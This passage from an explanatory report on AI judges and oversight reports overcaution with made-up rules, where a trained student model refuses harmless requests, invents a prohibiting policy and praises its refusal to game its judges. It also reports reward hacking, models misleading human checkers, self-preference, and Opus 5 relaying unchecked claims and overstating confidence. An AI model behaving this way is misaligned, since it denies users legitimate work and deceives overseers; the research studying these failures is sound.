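Liu and colleagues then used their judges in training. Students trained with a judge that didn't reason exploited it, whatever the judge's size. They earned nearly the maximum score from that judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Judges that reasoned seemed to solve the problem, because their students' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too.

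The researchers then read the answers and found that the student, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that prohibited them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the student replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write essays. gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. It preferred this student's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the student ahead of Gemini 2.5.

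| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Which judges the student deceived |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | The training judge |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | The training judge |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, trained only on gpt-oss-120b's scores | 85.1 | The training judge |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well | 85.9 | The training judge and gpt-oss-120b |

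A student much weaker than gpt-oss-120b found a way to deceive it, so a stronger judge would not have been enough to prevent deception in this training. The last two rows also show that a judge's agreement score predicts little, since two judges with almost the same score produced very different students. Learning from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have passed on its blind spots along with its standards.

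*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also found that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether students will exploit it. On hard problems, students exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three training runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run. Which flaw a student exploited first depended on how often the judge accepted a particular kind of bad answer and how often the student already produced it. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers from the student it will train, and test it again as the student changes.

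### Models that prefer their own work

In Epoch AI's test of real work, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing better than chance. They also found that the better a model was at this after fine-tuning, the more it favoured its own text.

If the judge is a copy of the student, this bias rewards the student for what it already does. It may also make the student's style more extreme, because the answers most typical of the model earn the highest scores. A judge from another model family could help if it has different weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so one trick working on both is weak evidence of how a judge from another company would have done.

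### Answers that mislead people

People who check a model's work can be misled as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to check answers about long stories, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to check programs, with ten minutes for each program. Reinforcement learning raised the checkers' approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the work was hardly more correct. In one of the story experiments, the share of wrong answers that the checkers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

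These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, written for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but question whether Wen and colleagues showed this happening under normal conditions.

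*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48% from the baseline. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have called this a success, but in a marketplace scenario the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements.

### Critics and debate

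A model can help people judge by pointing out problems for them to check. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to read. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. To create training examples, people inserted bugs into programs and described them. Someone who has planted a bug can tell whether the critic found it, even if the critic is the better programmer. On naturally occurring mistakes in a model's code, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those written by paid humans 63% of the time. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms and found about as many bugs as it did alone.

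The critic was no stronger than the GPT-4 models whose code it reviewed, so a model can be a useful critic of models as strong as itself. The method still depends on people being able to confirm a flaw once they know where to look.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater claims that a contract lets a tenant leave after six months. The other only has to quote the clause that requires twelve, which the judge can check even if they could never have reviewed the whole contract.

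In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The debaters in this test knew more than the judge but didn't necessarily reason better. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with letting a weaker model answer directly. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but gave mixed results when the judge and debaters had the same information. The second case is closer to a frontier developer's problem, because a judge may be able to see all of a difficult proof and still not follow it.

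### Who reviewed Claude Opus 5, and who reviews Mythos?

Anthropic used both weaker and stronger models to review Claude Opus 5 before its release. The weaker one, Opus 4.8, summarised the training episodes. It had access to Opus 5's private reasoning, so it could detect when an answer presented a guess as an analysis. Detecting a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer takes much less ability than solving the problem.

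The stronger model, Mythos 5, reviewed a nearly final draft of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic gave it access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortfalls. The draft didn't mention that Opus 5, when directing other AI agents, could pass on their claims without checking them, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims that it later retracted. Anthropic revised the text and plans to cover work with other agents in future assessments. Because Mythos 5 compared the draft with what Anthropic already knew, its review could reveal an omission but was unlikely to uncover a problem that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

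Mythos 5 was also the judge in Anthropic's main behavioural test. For each model, other Claude models ran about 3,200 sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Mythos 5 scored the transcripts. Opus 5 scored as better aligned than Mythos 5 on most measures, so the judge did not simply favour itself. It could still have missed faults that the two models share.

The same test includes scores for Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 graded its own behaviour. Anthropic can have a later model, such as Mythos 5.2, review Mythos 5 again, but then the later model has no stronger reviewer.

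An older model could read Mythos 5's training transcripts, as Opus 4.8 did for Opus 5. This may work less well because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning had drifted into a dense notation that was hard to read, which it didn't see in Opus 5. Anthropic can also examine the network's internal activity with a tool that translates it into words. In the case of Opus 5's prohibited command, the tool produced "deceptive" and "dishonest". Such a tool gives a weaker judge information missing from the transcript, but people still have to verify that the translations are accurate. A rival's best model might notice different faults, but Anthropic would have to show it training transcripts that companies normally keep secret.
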